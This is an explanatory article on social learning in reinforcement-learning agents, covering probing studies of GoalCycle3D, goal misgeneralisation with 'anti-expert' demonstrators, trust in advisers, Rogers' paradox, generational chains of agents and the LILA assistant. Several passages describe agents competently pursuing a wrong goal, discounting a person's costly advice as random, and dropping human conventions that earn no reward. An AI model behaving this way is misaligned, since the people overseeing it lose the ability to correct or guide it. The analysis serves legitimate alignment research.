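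They found the social neuron by *linear probing*, in which researchers train a simple classifier to read some fact from the internal values of a network whose weights are fixed. They ran the agent for 200 episodes, varying when the expert left, and recorded the memory values $h$ at every step along with whether the expert was present. They used 70% of these records to train the classifier and the rest to test it. In outline, it computes

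$$z = W(\alpha \odot h)$$

where $\alpha$ gives each of the 512 neurons a weight, $\odot$ multiplies the two lists item by item, and $W$ turns the result into two scores, one for "present" and one for "absent". A neuron with a weight above 0.05 counted as social. A small number of neurons passed this threshold and together held more than 90% of the total weight. Their values changed sharply when the expert disappeared.

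The classifier predicted the expert's presence accurately for agents trained with the attention loss, but poorly for an agent trained without it, in which no neuron passed the threshold. The researchers conclude that the loss is at least partly responsible for the social neurons. That is plausible, since the loss trains the memory to represent where the other player is. But the agent without it also failed to learn the task, so the comparison can't separate the direct effect of the loss from the effects of learning to follow.

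The researchers then randomized the values of the social neurons and, in a separate test, those of all the other neurons. The social neurons were reliable predictors by themselves. The researchers call these tests causal interventions, but they altered the data given to the classifier, not the memory of a running agent. The results show that the information is available in a few neurons, but not that the agent uses those neurons to decide whether to follow or to rely on memory. A direct test would set a social neuron to its "absent" value while the bot was still in view and check whether the agent stopped following.

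Bhoopchand and colleagues also write that the social neuron "encapsulates the notion of agency", which goes well beyond the evidence. The agent's laser beams already register another player as a distinct kind of object, so a neuron could signal that the expert is present without representing its aims or abilities.

They found the goal neuron less systematically, by looking for neurons whose activity varied in a distinctive way during an episode. The activity of this neuron, number 123, jumps when the agent enters a sphere, stays high while the agent is inside, dips slightly before the agent leaves and then falls to around zero. This happens with or without the expert. It also happens when the agent re-enters a sphere it has just left, which earns no reward, so the neuron's activity doesn't simply track reward.

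A neuron that registered only whether the agent was inside a sphere would show most of this pattern, but not all of it. When the agent was alone, the jump was smaller if the sphere was wrong or the agent had just been there. With the expert present, a wrong sphere no longer made the jump smaller. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* therefore suggests that the neuron anticipates reward and is related to decisiveness and intention. Since the agent receives its previous reward as an input, the smaller jumps might also be a response to the missing or negative point. The researchers chose the neuron because it looked interesting, illustrated the pattern with only a few episodes, and didn't change the neuron's value to see what the agent would do.

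The agent has to learn the order of the spheres from the demonstrator, but neither neuron encodes that order. Researchers could look for it by training the same kind of classifier to predict the next sphere from the agent's memory after the bot has gone. If they found it, they could alter the stored order in a running agent and see whether the agent changed its route.

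## What the agent does when the demonstrator is wrong

The GoalCycle3D agent copied a demonstrator's mistakes along with its knowledge. In one episode that Bhoopchand and colleagues plotted, a bot walked an incorrect route and disappeared halfway through. The agent kept following that route and losing points for the spheres it entered.

By then the demonstrator had left, so the agent had no one to follow, but it still repeated the route even though it received each penalty as an input. A demonstration is useful because its effect lasts after the demonstrator leaves, but here that lasting effect hurt the agent. In the simulation by Keßler and colleagues, learners that took their action values directly from an expert's behaviour also maintained their performance after the expert left. That expert was always competent, and a wrong one would presumably have done lasting damage.

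A single plotted episode can't show how often the agent behaves like this. Bhoopchand and colleagues call the behaviour a case of "objective misgeneralisation" and are not surprised by it, since the agent trained only with near-perfect experts.

### A bot that always goes to a wrong sphere

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) paired the same agent with an expert, a bot that acted at random, and an "anti-expert" that always went to an incorrect next sphere. They ran each pairing with 100 random seeds, in worlds 32 metres wide with obstacles and five spheres. The partner never dropped out.

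Suppose the correct loop is A, B, C, D, E. From A, the correct next sphere is either B or E. A bot that walks A, C, E, B, D and back to A never makes a correct move. A player that follows it gains a point for the first sphere and loses one at every sphere after that.

When paired with the anti-expert, the agent scored far below the 0 or 1 that a player usually gets by doing nothing or acting at random, because it kept following the anti-expert and incurring penalties. In a flat world of this size, an ordinary bot reaches a sphere about every 77 steps. If an anti-expert moved at that pace, a perfect follower would end an 1,800-step episode with a score of roughly -21. Obstacles would slow both players and reduce the loss. The agent also followed the random bot, but that bot seldom enters a sphere, so following it can't lead to many penalties.

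The agent could have learned as much about the correct loop from the anti-expert as from an expert. Five spheres form ten pairs, and the correct loop joins five of them. Following the anti-expert for one lap earns a penalty on each of the other five, so the agent could infer that the unpenalized pairs make up the correct loop. Shah and colleagues had a more modest expectation, that the agent should follow the anti-expert to the first wrong sphere, notice the penalty, and start exploring for itself.

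### A wrong goal or a missing skill

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues a wrong goal in new situations. An agent that has broken down also scores badly, so a low score alone isn't evidence of goal misgeneralisation. To show what a breakdown looks like, Shah and colleagues turned the agent's observations upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. With the anti-expert, the agent found its way around obstacles and kept up with its partner, so its skills were intact but it used them to pursue the wrong goal.

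The test worlds were wider than the 26 metres that the agent's training had reached, and the extra width alone might have hurt its performance. Pairing the agent with an expert rules that out, because the agent then does about as well as the expert, according to the companion page to *Goal Misgeneralization*. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a similar check for other environments, in which the researchers confirm that the agent performs well wherever the right and wrong goals agree. Where the goals differ, they also score the agent on the wrong goal, but never use that score in training.

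Formally, goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model is *capable* of the intended task in a new situation, but its behaviour is *consistent with* a different goal. A model is capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. This definition does not require the network to represent a goal or to want anything.

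The GoalCycle3D agent fits the second part of the definition better than the first. To do well beside an anti-expert, an agent has to find the correct order by experiment, and this agent may never have learned how. It couldn't solve the task in the episode without a bot that Bhoopchand and colleagues plotted, and its curriculum kept it from reaching the phase in which a simpler agent began to experiment. Perhaps it could have learned with a little tuning, but Shah and colleagues don't report trying that. Still, a missing skill can't explain the size of the loss, because even an agent that couldn't experiment could have scored 0 by standing still.

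### Two rules that earn the same reward

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) gives two candidate goals, visiting the spheres in the correct order and following the red agent. Because the training bot sometimes dropped out, the rule the agent learned must be slightly longer, something like "follow the partner, and repeat its route when it has gone".

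| Situation | Visit the spheres in the right order | Follow the partner, then repeat its route |
|---|---|---|
| Expert in view (training) | Gains points | Gains the same points |
| Expert gone (training) | Gains points | Gains the same points |
| Anti-expert in view (test) | Gains points after some exploring | Loses a point at nearly every sphere |
| Anti-expert gone (test) | Gains points | Goes on losing points |

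Both rules earn the same reward in the first two rows, so which one the network learns depends on which is easier to learn. Following has several advantages, including that the partner is visible while the order is hidden, and that the attention loss had already trained the network to track the partner's position.

It may seem odd that an agent would ignore its own penalties, but in its training worlds that was sound reasoning. Let $q$ be the share of bots that are always wrong, and $\varepsilon$ the chance that an agent following a good bot blunders into a wrong sphere by accident. After $k$ penalties in a row, the odds that the bot is a wrong one are

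$$\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{k}}$$

If one bot in ten is wrong and the agent itself errs on one visit in twenty, a single penalty makes it 69% likely that the bot is wrong, and a second raises this to 98%. In GoalCycle3D the share of wrong bots, $q$, was zero, so every penalty the agent received while following a bot in training came from its own error. With $q$ at zero, the probability that the bot is wrong stays at zero after any number of penalties.

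The curriculum probably made matters worse, because an agent that can rely on a bot gets little practice in working out the order from its penalties. Shah and colleagues paired only the agent from the full curriculum with an anti-expert. The simpler agent, which had learned to experiment, would be worth testing in the same way.

### Training with fallible demonstrators

Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training the agent with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones whose objectives differ from the agent's. This raises $q$ above zero in the formula. They expect the agent to develop *selective social learning*, which means deciding whom to copy, when to copy and when to explore alone.

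Shah and colleagues tried the same kind of remedy on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player should collect a coin. When the coin was always at the far right of the level during training, agents learned to run to the right and mostly ignored a coin placed elsewhere. When its position varied within just the last fifth of the level, agents learned to collect coins anywhere. But it is hard to know in advance what to vary. A designer who has seen the anti-expert result will add bots that give wrong demonstrations, but people can mislead an agent in ways that no designer has anticipated.

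Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing the proposal in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*. Their agents trained beside a demonstrator that had access to the full state of the world, including what the agents couldn't see. The researchers deliberately corrupted some of that information, so the demonstrator walked purposefully to the wrong place, as a mistaken person would. The noisy GoalCycle3D bots, by contrast, had wobbled on their way to the right place. Each episode consisted of several trials in the same world. The demonstrator was always visible in the first trial, less often in each later one, and never in the last.

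These agents learned to use a demonstrator without copying everything it did. When trained agents became demonstrators for others, performance rose from one generation to the next, which couldn't happen if each learner merely reproduced what it saw. The agents needed no auxiliary loss to learn this. But their selectivity was limited. The demonstrator in training made mistakes but always pursued the same goal as the learner, so the learners never trained with a hostile demonstrator or one that had a different goal. In the main tests, the researchers also picked the best performer of each generation to be the next demonstrator, so the learners didn't have to decide whom to copy.

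The most direct test would be to retrain the GoalCycle3D agent with anti-experts among its bots and then repeat Shah and colleagues' experiment, but nobody seems to have published this. The remedy is therefore plausible but unproven for that agent. Ndousse and colleagues' imperfect experts don't settle the question, because none of them was systematically wrong.

Other researchers build selectivity in by hand. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, consider an agent that receives suggested actions from an adviser of unknown quality. The agent assumes that the adviser suggests action $\sigma$ in state $s$ with probability

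$$p(\sigma \mid s, \lambda) \propto e^{\lambda Q(s,\sigma)}$$

where $Q(s,\sigma)$ is the long-run value of that action and $\lambda$ measures the adviser's quality. An adviser with $\lambda = 0$ picks at random, and one with $\lambda = 10$ almost always picks the best action. The agent starts with five candidate values of $\lambda$ and updates their probabilities with every suggestion. The table gives average scores in one version of RockSample, a standard test problem in which a simulated rover looks for valuable rocks.

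| True quality of the adviser | No advice | Trusts the advice | Infers the adviser's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 1$ | 21.6 | 12.4 | 23.6 |
| $\lambda = 2$ | 21.6 | 21.1 | 26.3 |
| $\lambda = 5$ | 21.6 | 27.6 | 27.8 |

An agent that trusted a poor adviser scored over 40% below what it could get alone. An agent that inferred the adviser's quality still gained a little from the same advice, and it lost nothing when the adviser was good. These results show how much it helps to be selective about advice, but not whether training on reward alone would produce that selectivity. The candidate values of $\lambda$ also range only from a random adviser to a nearly perfect one. An adviser that favors bad actions would need a negative $\lambda$, so at worst the agent can conclude that its adviser is guessing.

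An adviser who is not an expert overall may still know one part of the task well, so *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (2026) argues for learners that can pick out partial expertise. A single level of trust for each adviser would be too coarse for this.

### When copying pays

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers modeled a population in a changing world, where each individual either finds out for itself what works or copies somebody else. In his model, copying doesn't make the population better off, even though it takes less effort than learning alone. This result became known as Rogers' paradox.

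A simplified calculation shows why, using numbers from Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*. An explorer finds the right behaviour with probability 0.66 and gives up 5% of its payoff as the cost of exploring, so on average it gets $0.95 \times 0.66 = 0.627$. A copier pays nothing. It picks someone at random and succeeds if that individual has the right behaviour and the world hasn't just changed, which it does in one step out of a hundred. If a share $x$ of the population copies, the share with the right behaviour settles at

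$$q = \frac{0.66\,(1-x)}{1-0.99\,x}$$

and a copier gets $0.99q$. (Here $q$ measures how many individuals are right, not how many bots are wrong.)

| Share of copiers | Explorer's payoff | Copier's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.627 | 0.653 |
| 81% | 0.627 | 0.627 |
| 95% | 0.627 | 0.549 |

The first copiers do better than the explorers, so others start copying too. As more individuals copy, fewer check what currently works, and copiers increasingly pass on outdated behaviour. By the time 81% of the population copies, the advantage is gone, and everyone gets 0.627, the same as they would get if copying were impossible.

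Copying does raise the average if copiers check the result. A *critical social learner* copies first, sees whether the behaviour works, and explores only if it doesn't. If copying succeeds with probability $p_s$ and exploring with probability $p_i$, the combination succeeds with probability

$$p = 1 - (1-p_s)(1-p_i)$$

With both at 0.627, this gives 0.86. The calculation assumes that the learner can tell, without penalty, whether what it copied has worked. A GoalCycle3D agent can, because its score changes when it enters a sphere. By this theory's standard, the agent's mistake with the anti-expert was to copy without checking the result.

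Rendell and colleagues found more support for copying in a computer tournament reported in 2010. Entrants submitted strategies for a simulated world with many possible behaviours, whose payoffs changed over time. At each turn, a strategy could try something new, observe others, or use a behaviour it already knew. The winner learned almost entirely by observing and gave less weight to older information. Copying worked well because individuals usually performed the best behaviour they knew, which filtered out bad behaviours for anyone watching. An expert bot shows only good behaviour, but an agent that copies without checking has no defence against an anti-expert, which shows only behaviour that fails.

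Collins and colleagues added an AI system to Rogers' model. At each step, the system takes on the population's average knowledge, and people can copy it without penalty. Adding it didn't change the average level of knowledge at equilibrium. They then made the system unavailable whenever people could expect to do better by exploring. People relied on it much less, but the average still didn't change. The average rose when people looked at the system's answer and explored for themselves if it was wrong, though this helped less in a world that changed very quickly.

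The researchers also considered the possibility that relying on the AI system makes people worse at finding things out for themselves. Each time a person learned from the system, their success rate at exploring fell by 10%, so ten uses would leave about a third of the original rate. Even critical learners then ended up knowing less than critical learners without this handicap. Letting them learn from other people as well, at a higher cost but without the loss of skill, kept the population's knowledge high. Collins and colleagues stress that the simulations leave out nearly everything about real people and real AI systems, but the results do suggest that it is worth protecting the ability of both people and AI systems to check what they learn.

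### Advice that looks costly

A critical learner needs some standard by which to judge what it has copied. In GoalCycle3D the standard is the reward, which is correct, complete and immediate, so an agent would be right to stop following any demonstrator who led it into penalties. Outside a game, people often intervene because the agent's reward leaves something out. For example, someone might steer a delivery robot along a longer route to avoid waking a baby. The detour slows the robot and improves nothing that its reward measures, so the robot can't distinguish this person from someone who doesn't know the way.

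Asmar and Kochenderfer's formula shows how quickly an agent can lose trust in a person. They give the example of three actions with values 5, 4 and 3. Suppose a person recommends the third, perhaps correctly, because of something the agent's values leave out. If the agent is sure of its state and starts with equal belief in $\lambda = 0, 1, 2, 5$ and $10$, one such suggestion makes it 76% confident that $\lambda = 0$, meaning that the person is choosing at random. A second such suggestion raises this to 93%.

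The agent can also explain surprising advice by concluding that its own beliefs about the world are wrong. The method relies on this to learn from good advisers, but it works only if the fact the adviser has in mind is among the possibilities the agent considers. An adviser can convey where a valuable rock is but can't convey an objection to collecting rocks, because the framework assumes that both parties want the same thing.

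The problem gets worse if the agent learns its standard from the people it is judging. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), a system learns a reward from several people's preferences between behaviours while also learning how far to trust each person. People whose preferences agree with the learned reward gain influence. In the experiments, this separated reliable people from unreliable ones. The analysis also shows that if the learned reward headed in the opposite direction to the true one, the system would trust the adversarial people and distrust the reliable ones, and further feedback would reinforce the mistake.

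Choosing demonstrators with similar preferences has a similar drawback. *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (2023) notes that imitation learning usually assumes a single possible demonstrator, and suggests that machines should select whom to imitate. A demonstrator who wants what the agent wants can teach it how to get it. But if the agent's goal is wrong, the people best placed to correct it have different preferences, and an agent that selects for similarity will pass them over.

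Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several candidate goals that all fit the training data, and having the system defer to people when these disagree. This makes sense for most kinds of goal misgeneralisation. It helps less when the candidates are "follow the partner" and "get the order right" and the partner is a person, because the goals then disagree about whether to defer to that person.

An agent can stop trusting a demonstrator without writing it off for good. One version of Asmar and Kochenderfer's agent allows for changes in the adviser's quality over time, so its opinion of the adviser drifts back towards uncertainty. With a 5% chance of change at each step, this lowered the score by at most 0.3 points in the version of RockSample shown above. An agent could also wait for several penalties before it stops following. Waiting longer loses more points when the demonstrator is wrong,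 but makes it more likely that a route with early penalties has time to produce a larger reward. Designers could measure this trade-off in GoalCycle3D by adding a bot that leads the agent through a penalty on the way to a larger reward. Training with that bot alongside anti-experts would give the agent a reason to distinguish bad advice from advice that lowers its score only at first, at least where the benefit eventually appears in its own score.

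## Agents that learn from earlier generations of agents

A script can demonstrate only what its author knows how to do. For harder tasks, Bhoopchand and colleagues suggested using trained agents as demonstrators for new ones, and Cook and colleagues built chains of this kind. Each generation watches the one before it and then tries to improve on what it saw. The researchers speak of *cultural accumulation* only if the chain does better than one agent could with the same experience. If $G$ generations live for $T$ steps each, the last of them has to earn more than a single agent that lives for $G \times T$ steps:

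$$R_T(\text{generation } G) > R_{G \times T}(\text{single agent})$$

Here $R$ is the reward, and the subscript gives the length of one agent's life.

With *in-context accumulation*, a generation is one episode, and all generations share the same fixed weights but differ in what their memory holds. With *in-weights accumulation*, a generation is a whole training run, and each run trains a new network.

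### Three tasks with long solutions

In Memory Sequence, the agent predicts a random sequence of up to 24 digits, gaining a point for each correct digit and losing one for each wrong one. Goal Sequence is a variant of Goal Cycle in which Cook and colleagues replaced the loop of goals with a sequence that doesn't repeat, because an agent that has worked out the loop has nothing left to discover. The grid is 7 by 7 squares, and the agent sees only the 3 by 3 squares in front of it.

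The third task is a version of the travelling salesperson problem. The agent has to visit every city by the shortest route it can find, without seeing where some or all of the cities are. A move to a city at distance $d$ earns $(\sqrt{2}-d)/\sqrt{2}$, so shorter moves earn more. If the agent chooses a city a second time, it loses a point and the attempt ends.

Memory Sequence shows why such tasks take more than one short life to complete. In the in-context version, there are three possible digits, a life consists of four trials, and a wrong digit ends the trial. A player that never repeats a mistake guesses wrong 0, 1 or 2 times per digit, or once on average. It therefore learns about four digits per life and needs about 24 trials, or six lives, to learn all 24.

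A single agent with a perfect memory could use those 24 trials as well as a chain of generations could, because it would remember everything that each generation has to pass on to the next. If a chain does better than a single agent, the reason must be the weaknesses of real learners.

### One episode per generation

The shared weights come from an earlier phase of training beside Cook and colleagues' deliberately fallible demonstrator, which they call an *oracle*. An episode has $K$ trials in the same world, numbered from 0. At each step of trial $k$, the agent can see the oracle with probability

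$$p_{\text{obs}} = 1 - \frac{k}{K-1}$$

With four trials, the agent sees the oracle all of the time in the first trial, two thirds of the time in the second, one third in the third and never in the fourth. The agent also receives the trial number as an input. Expert dropout in GoalCycle3D served a similar purpose, but the demonstrator came and went at random times.

After training, the researchers fix the weights, remove the oracle and start the chain in a new world:

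1. A newcomer begins with a blank memory. It plays its trials beside a member of the previous generation, which it sees less and less often.
2. Just before the newcomer's last trial, the program saves the contents of its memory. The newcomer then plays that trial alone.
3. The program picks the member of the generation that earned the most in its last trial.
4. That member becomes the demonstrator. At the start of every trial in the next generation, the program restores its saved memory, so it plays its last trial over and over.
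5. The next newcomer enters the same world, again with a blank memory.

The newcomer never receives the saved memory, so it can learn only from what the demonstrator does. The demonstrator can't see the newcomer, because in training the agent was always alone in its last trial. In Memory Sequence, the newcomer instead sees the whole previous generation, ranked by performance.

### One training run per generation

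For in-weights accumulation, Cook and colleagues drop the oracle and the separate training phase. Each generation starts from random weights and trains with PPO in worlds that also contain a trained network from the generation before. The demonstrator's weights no longer change. At step $t$ of a run of $T$ steps, the newcomer sees it with probability

$$p_{\text{obs}} = 1 - \frac{t}{T-1}$$

Each agent can rely on the demonstrator at the start of its training, sees it half of the time at the midpoint, and is alone at the end. The best agent in each generation then becomes the demonstrator for the next. The first generation's demonstrator is an untrained network, so all the skill passed down comes from the agents' own reward.

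The sequence of digits or goals, or the layout of the cities, stays the same throughout training and across generations. A run in Memory Sequence takes 100,000 steps, while the training phase of the in-context version takes about eight million. Each new agent here learns only from its own reward, whereas older generational methods train each new network to reproduce its predecessor's outputs.

### Compared with one long life

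The baselines for the in-context chains were agents trained by RL², a standard method for teaching a network with memory to adapt over several trials. Some trained on episodes as long as a single generation, and others on episodes as long as the whole chain. In Memory Sequence, the later generations outscored both kinds of baseline and the noisy oracles they had trained with. The chain also clearly outscored the RL² agents in Goal Sequence.

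In the travelling salesperson task, routes grew shorter from one generation to the next. Agents trained on long episodes hardly learned anything, so Cook and colleagues compared the chain of generations only with agents that had never trained on episodes that long. Unlike the agents in the chain, the RL² agents had also never trained beside an oracle. Some of the chain's advantage may come from training with an oracle rather than from the succession of generations.

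The in-weights results don't have this problem. In Memory Sequence, agents outperformed a single agent trained for the length of five generations after just one round of accumulation. In the travelling salesperson task, they beat a single run as long as five generations after two, though later generations added less. In Goal Sequence, the chain beat a single run as long as four rounds of accumulation. These results are all averages over ten seeds.

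The comparison still somewhat favors the chain because it counts only one learner's experience per generation, even though each generation had three to eight members and the best one usually became the demonstrator. A stricter test would give the single agent as many separate attempts and keep the best.

Cook and colleagues suggest that long lives were wasted because of *primacy bias*, a network's tendency to fit its early experience and then settle too soon. A new generation starts with fresh weights, so the restart alone might explain the gain. To check this, they periodically reset the last two layers of a network that trained without a predecessor. The resets helped, but combining them with accumulation helped more, which suggests that watching the predecessor also contributes.

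### Oracles that are too accurate

Cook and colleagues trained agents for in-context accumulation in Memory Sequence with oracles of different accuracy, and the most accurate oracles produced worse chains. In imitation from recordings, by contrast, better demonstrations generally produce better imitators. Their explanation for the worse chains is that an agent with a nearly perfect demonstrator learns to rely on it and gets little practice in finding things out. If the oracle was too random, agents didn't learn to use a demonstrator at all.

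The best oracle accuracy depended on the task. Goal Sequence needed more reliable, though still imperfect, oracles because the agent first has to find the demonstrator and keep it in view, and it has little reason to learn to do so if the demonstrator is often wrong. Even these agents relied too much on their predecessors, since their scores usually dipped in the last trial or two, when they were mostly alone.

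The need for some exploration recalls Rogers' paradox. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026), an overview of simulation methods, describes the same need in populations generally. In *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution* (2026), sharing solutions overcame the limits of individual learning only when agents learned more from agents whose solutions were correct.

### When knowledge accumulates and when it stalls

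A small calculation with invented numbers shows how copying and exploring combine. Let $K_g$ be the number of useful facts that generation $g$ knows. Suppose that each generation retains a fraction $r$ of what its predecessor knew and adds $d$ discoveries of its own:

$$K_{g+1} = r K_g + d$$

Knowledge grows as long as the discoveries outnumber the losses, $d > (1-r)K_g$. The losses grow with the stock of knowledge, so the chain approaches a ceiling of

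$$K^* = \frac{d}{1-r}$$

The table starts each chain with no knowledge.

| Kind of learner | Retains | Adds | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 5 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only explores | 0% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mostly copies | 95% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 4 |
| Copies and explores | 80% | 4 | 4 | 7.2 | 13.4 | 20 |

The learner that mostly copies has the best retention and the lowest ceiling. Like an agent trained with an oracle that was too accurate, it can preserve what it is given but adds almost nothing. For the learner that both copies and explores, either halving the losses or doubling the discoveries would raise the ceiling from 20 to 40. Only a chain with perfect retention is limited solely by the size of the task.

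Real chains probably stall sooner than this. A newcomer with more to learn from its predecessor has less time left to explore, so $d$ is likely to fall as $K$ rises. In Goal Sequence, an in-context trial lasts only 30 steps, and an agent that spends most of them repeating known goals has few left to find the next one.

### If the first demonstrator were a person

None of Cook and colleagues' chains began with a person, so what follows is an inference from the way the chains work. Suppose that a person who knows $H$ facts acts as the demonstrator for the first generation. After $g$ generations, the chain knows

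$$K_g = r^g H + d\,\frac{1-r^g}{1-r}$$

The first term is what remains of the person's demonstration. If each generation retains 80%, it falls to 33% after five generations and 11% after ten. This may not matter much for useful facts, because a later generation can rediscover a fact that earns reward. But once a generation drops a convention that earns no reward, nothing in the task would lead a later generation to bring it back.

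A convention that lowers reward should disappear faster than a harmless one. If the delivery robot takes a detour to avoid waking a baby, a successor that tries the shorter route earns more reward and is more likely to be selected as the next demonstrator. Suppose that each of three newcomers has a 90% chance of keeping the detour, and that dropping it always produces the highest score. The detour then survives a generation only if all three keep it, which has probability $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$, falling to 0.21 over five generations. A harmless habit with the same 90% retention would survive five generations with probability 0.59, because it has no effect on who becomes the demonstrator.

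Some unrewarded conventions could last much longer. In GoalCycle3D, both directions round the loop earn the same points, yet every correct loop that the agent completed ran in the bot's direction. The agent has to copy the bot's route to earn points, and copying the route includes copying its direction. That test implies a mismatch rate below 0.3%. If every handover in a chain stayed below that rate, the first demonstrator's direction would survive 100 generations without a break at least about three times in four. The conventions at greatest risk are therefore the ones an agent can leave out without losing reward.

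Researchers could test this quickly, since training in Cook and colleagues' tasks takes minutes. They could begin a chain with a demonstrator that has a harmless habit, such as keeping to the edge of the grid, and count how many generations the habit lasts. In a second chain, they could penalize the habit slightly.

### Chains that mix people and machines

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, studied learning in the other direction, from machines to people. Their 1,155 participants chose ten moves through networks of links worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept several early losses to reach the links worth 400, but people tend to avoid losses and settle for immediate gains.

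The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three first-generation players were programs trained by reinforcement learning. From the second generation on, each participant saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one as a demonstrator, then watched and repeated that player's moves. Participants knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

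In the populations without machines, one participant in 600 discovered the best strategy. In 9 of the 15 mixed populations, people used the machines' strategy in every later generation, even after the machines had gone, and many could describe it in their own words. In the other six, the strategy appeared for a while and then died out.

In the first generation that could choose, 90% of participants picked a machine as their demonstrator. By the last generation, every player in the mixed populations descended from a machine through the chain of chosen demonstrators. This is direct evidence that choosing demonstrators by score can eliminate lines that began with a person within four handovers, even when all the learners are human. It is weaker evidence about human conventions, because the experiment recorded scores and moves, and participants brought their own habits to the task regardless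 of whom they watched.

In a simulation of the same design, Brinkmann and colleagues varied how hard a strategy was to discover and to pass on. Machines had a lasting effect only when agents learned from the best performer rather than from a demonstrator picked at random. Learning from the best performer helps preserve a strategy that raises the score, because only a few learners need to pick it up for others to find and copy them. It doesn't help preserve a convention that leaves the score unchanged. The researchers also note that people may have good ethical or social reasons for not using some strategies that a machine discovers. The next generation can't learn those reasons from a list of average scores.

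### Written records and copied weights

Words can describe things that a demonstration leaves out. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built agents that play simple video games and write advice for the next player, and they ran chains of ten agents with two lives each. An agent considers many possible sets of rules, or theories, $T$. It judges each one by its own experience $E$ and by the advice $L$ it has received:

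$$P(T \mid E, L) \propto P(E \mid T)\,P(L \mid T)\,P(T)$$

A language model estimates $P(L \mid T)$, the probability that someone who believed theory $T$ would have written advice $L$. Advice such as "avoid yellow" then raises the probability of theories in which yellow objects are deadly. The agent later writes its own advice from the theory it finds most probable. Advice helped both people and agents avoid dangers and make key discoveries sooner, including when it passed between people and agents.

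The design also suggests that a human convention could be lost in a single step. A theory in these games consists of types of objects, the effects of collisions, rewards, and conditions for winning and losing. If a person writes "stay off the grass, the neighbours mind" but walking on the grass has no effect in the game, no theory can represent the request, so the agent can't pass it on to its successor. This too is an inference, since Colas and colleagues didn't test such a message.

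Copying weights avoids losing skills between generations. *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026) models social learning as cloning. In its simulations, individual learners discovered farming, and cloning then stabilised it. But an outsider can't read the skills a clone inherits. *Time Without Death* (Liu, 2026) compared a simulated population that copied the skills of dying agents with one whose newcomers could learn only from a shared record. Individuals did about equally well in both. Fresh agents given only the record scored 0.93 in the population that relied on it and 0.50, or chance, in the population that copied skills. This difference follows partly from the design, because agents in the copying population never wrote anything down. When Liu made record-keeping a trait that carried a penalty and could evolve, it evolved only weakly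 and only in some conditions.

In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated society of language-model agents, culture accumulated only when agents repeatedly reused and extended what earlier agents had made. When agents could pass things on only through messages, lines of descent stayed short and fragmented.

The main advantage of a lasting record of a human demonstration is that losses need not compound across generations. If the tenth generation can watch the original recording, it retains the fraction $r$ of it instead of $r^{10}$. This works only while the recording remains available. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025), a population of language-model agents keeps a shared memory of limited size, ranks its entries, discards the lowest-ranked when the memory is full, and then trains on the rest. Under a rule like that, a human demonstration would last only until enough higher-ranked entries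 displaced it, unless the designers reserved a place for it.

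## Agents that watch a person to find out what the person wants

Chains of agents tend to lose a human convention that earns no reward. A designer can try to prevent this by basing the reward on the person's wishes and hiding those wishes from the agent. In the navigation experiments, the demonstrator knew how to reach a goal that the environment already rewarded, but here the agent has to work out the goal itself from what the demonstrator does.

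### Lemons or plums

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, used a method called LILA to train agents to find out what a person wants by watching them. A *principal* and an *assistant* move around a 5-by-5 grid that holds ten objects of two kinds. In each episode, one kind is worth 1 point and the other is worth −1, and only the principal knows which is which. When either player enters a square with an object, the object disappears and both players get its points. An episode lasts ten steps.

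The assistant never sees these points during an episode, and they only affect how its weights change afterwards. It must therefore work out what the principal wants from the principal's behaviour alone. The GoalCycle3D agent, by contrast, received its penalties as an input and could in principle have used them to detect a bad demonstrator.

During training, the principal is another neural network, which a person will later replace. Both networks start untrained and learn together. They can't send messages, so the principal can inform the assistant only by how it moves.

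The researchers trained ten pairs and tested them on 100 new layouts. They also ran a version in which the pair lost 0.4 points each time the principal moved.

| Players | Score when moving is free | Assistant's part | Score when the principal pays to move | Assistant's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | 4.0 | – | 1.2 | – |
| With an assistant that has no memory | 4.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
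| With the LILA assistant | 4.6 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| With an assistant that knows the aim from the start | 4.9 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

When the principal was penalized for moving, it did very little and left the collecting to the assistant. In one episode it stayed still, and the assistant could tell from this which objects to collect.

When the players could see only the squares next to them, the assistant learned to accompany the principal until the principal made a revealing move, then went off to collect objects by itself. In a smaller world with a single object, where the assistant knew the aim in half of the episodes, it learned to ask by stepping into the principal's view. The principal then walked up until it could see the object, and took one more step towards it only if the object was worth collecting. This world had only eight possible tasks, so the researchers had to test the pair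 on the tasks it had trained on.

Ten people then replaced the trained principal in a version with lemons and plums. Each played 20 games with the assistant and 20 alone. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 without it, while the trained principal and assistant averaged 4.6 together. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout. Excluding those games, people averaged 4.7 with the assistant, so it coordinated well with them when it identified the right fruit. The averages imply that people scored very roughly half a point when it collected the wrong fruit, far less than they averaged alone.

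Woodward and colleagues attribute these mistakes to co-adaptation. Two networks that learn together develop habits that work between them but convey nothing to other partners. In the narrow-view version, for example, the players tended to start every episode by stepping in the same direction, but that direction differed between training runs.

### The assistance game

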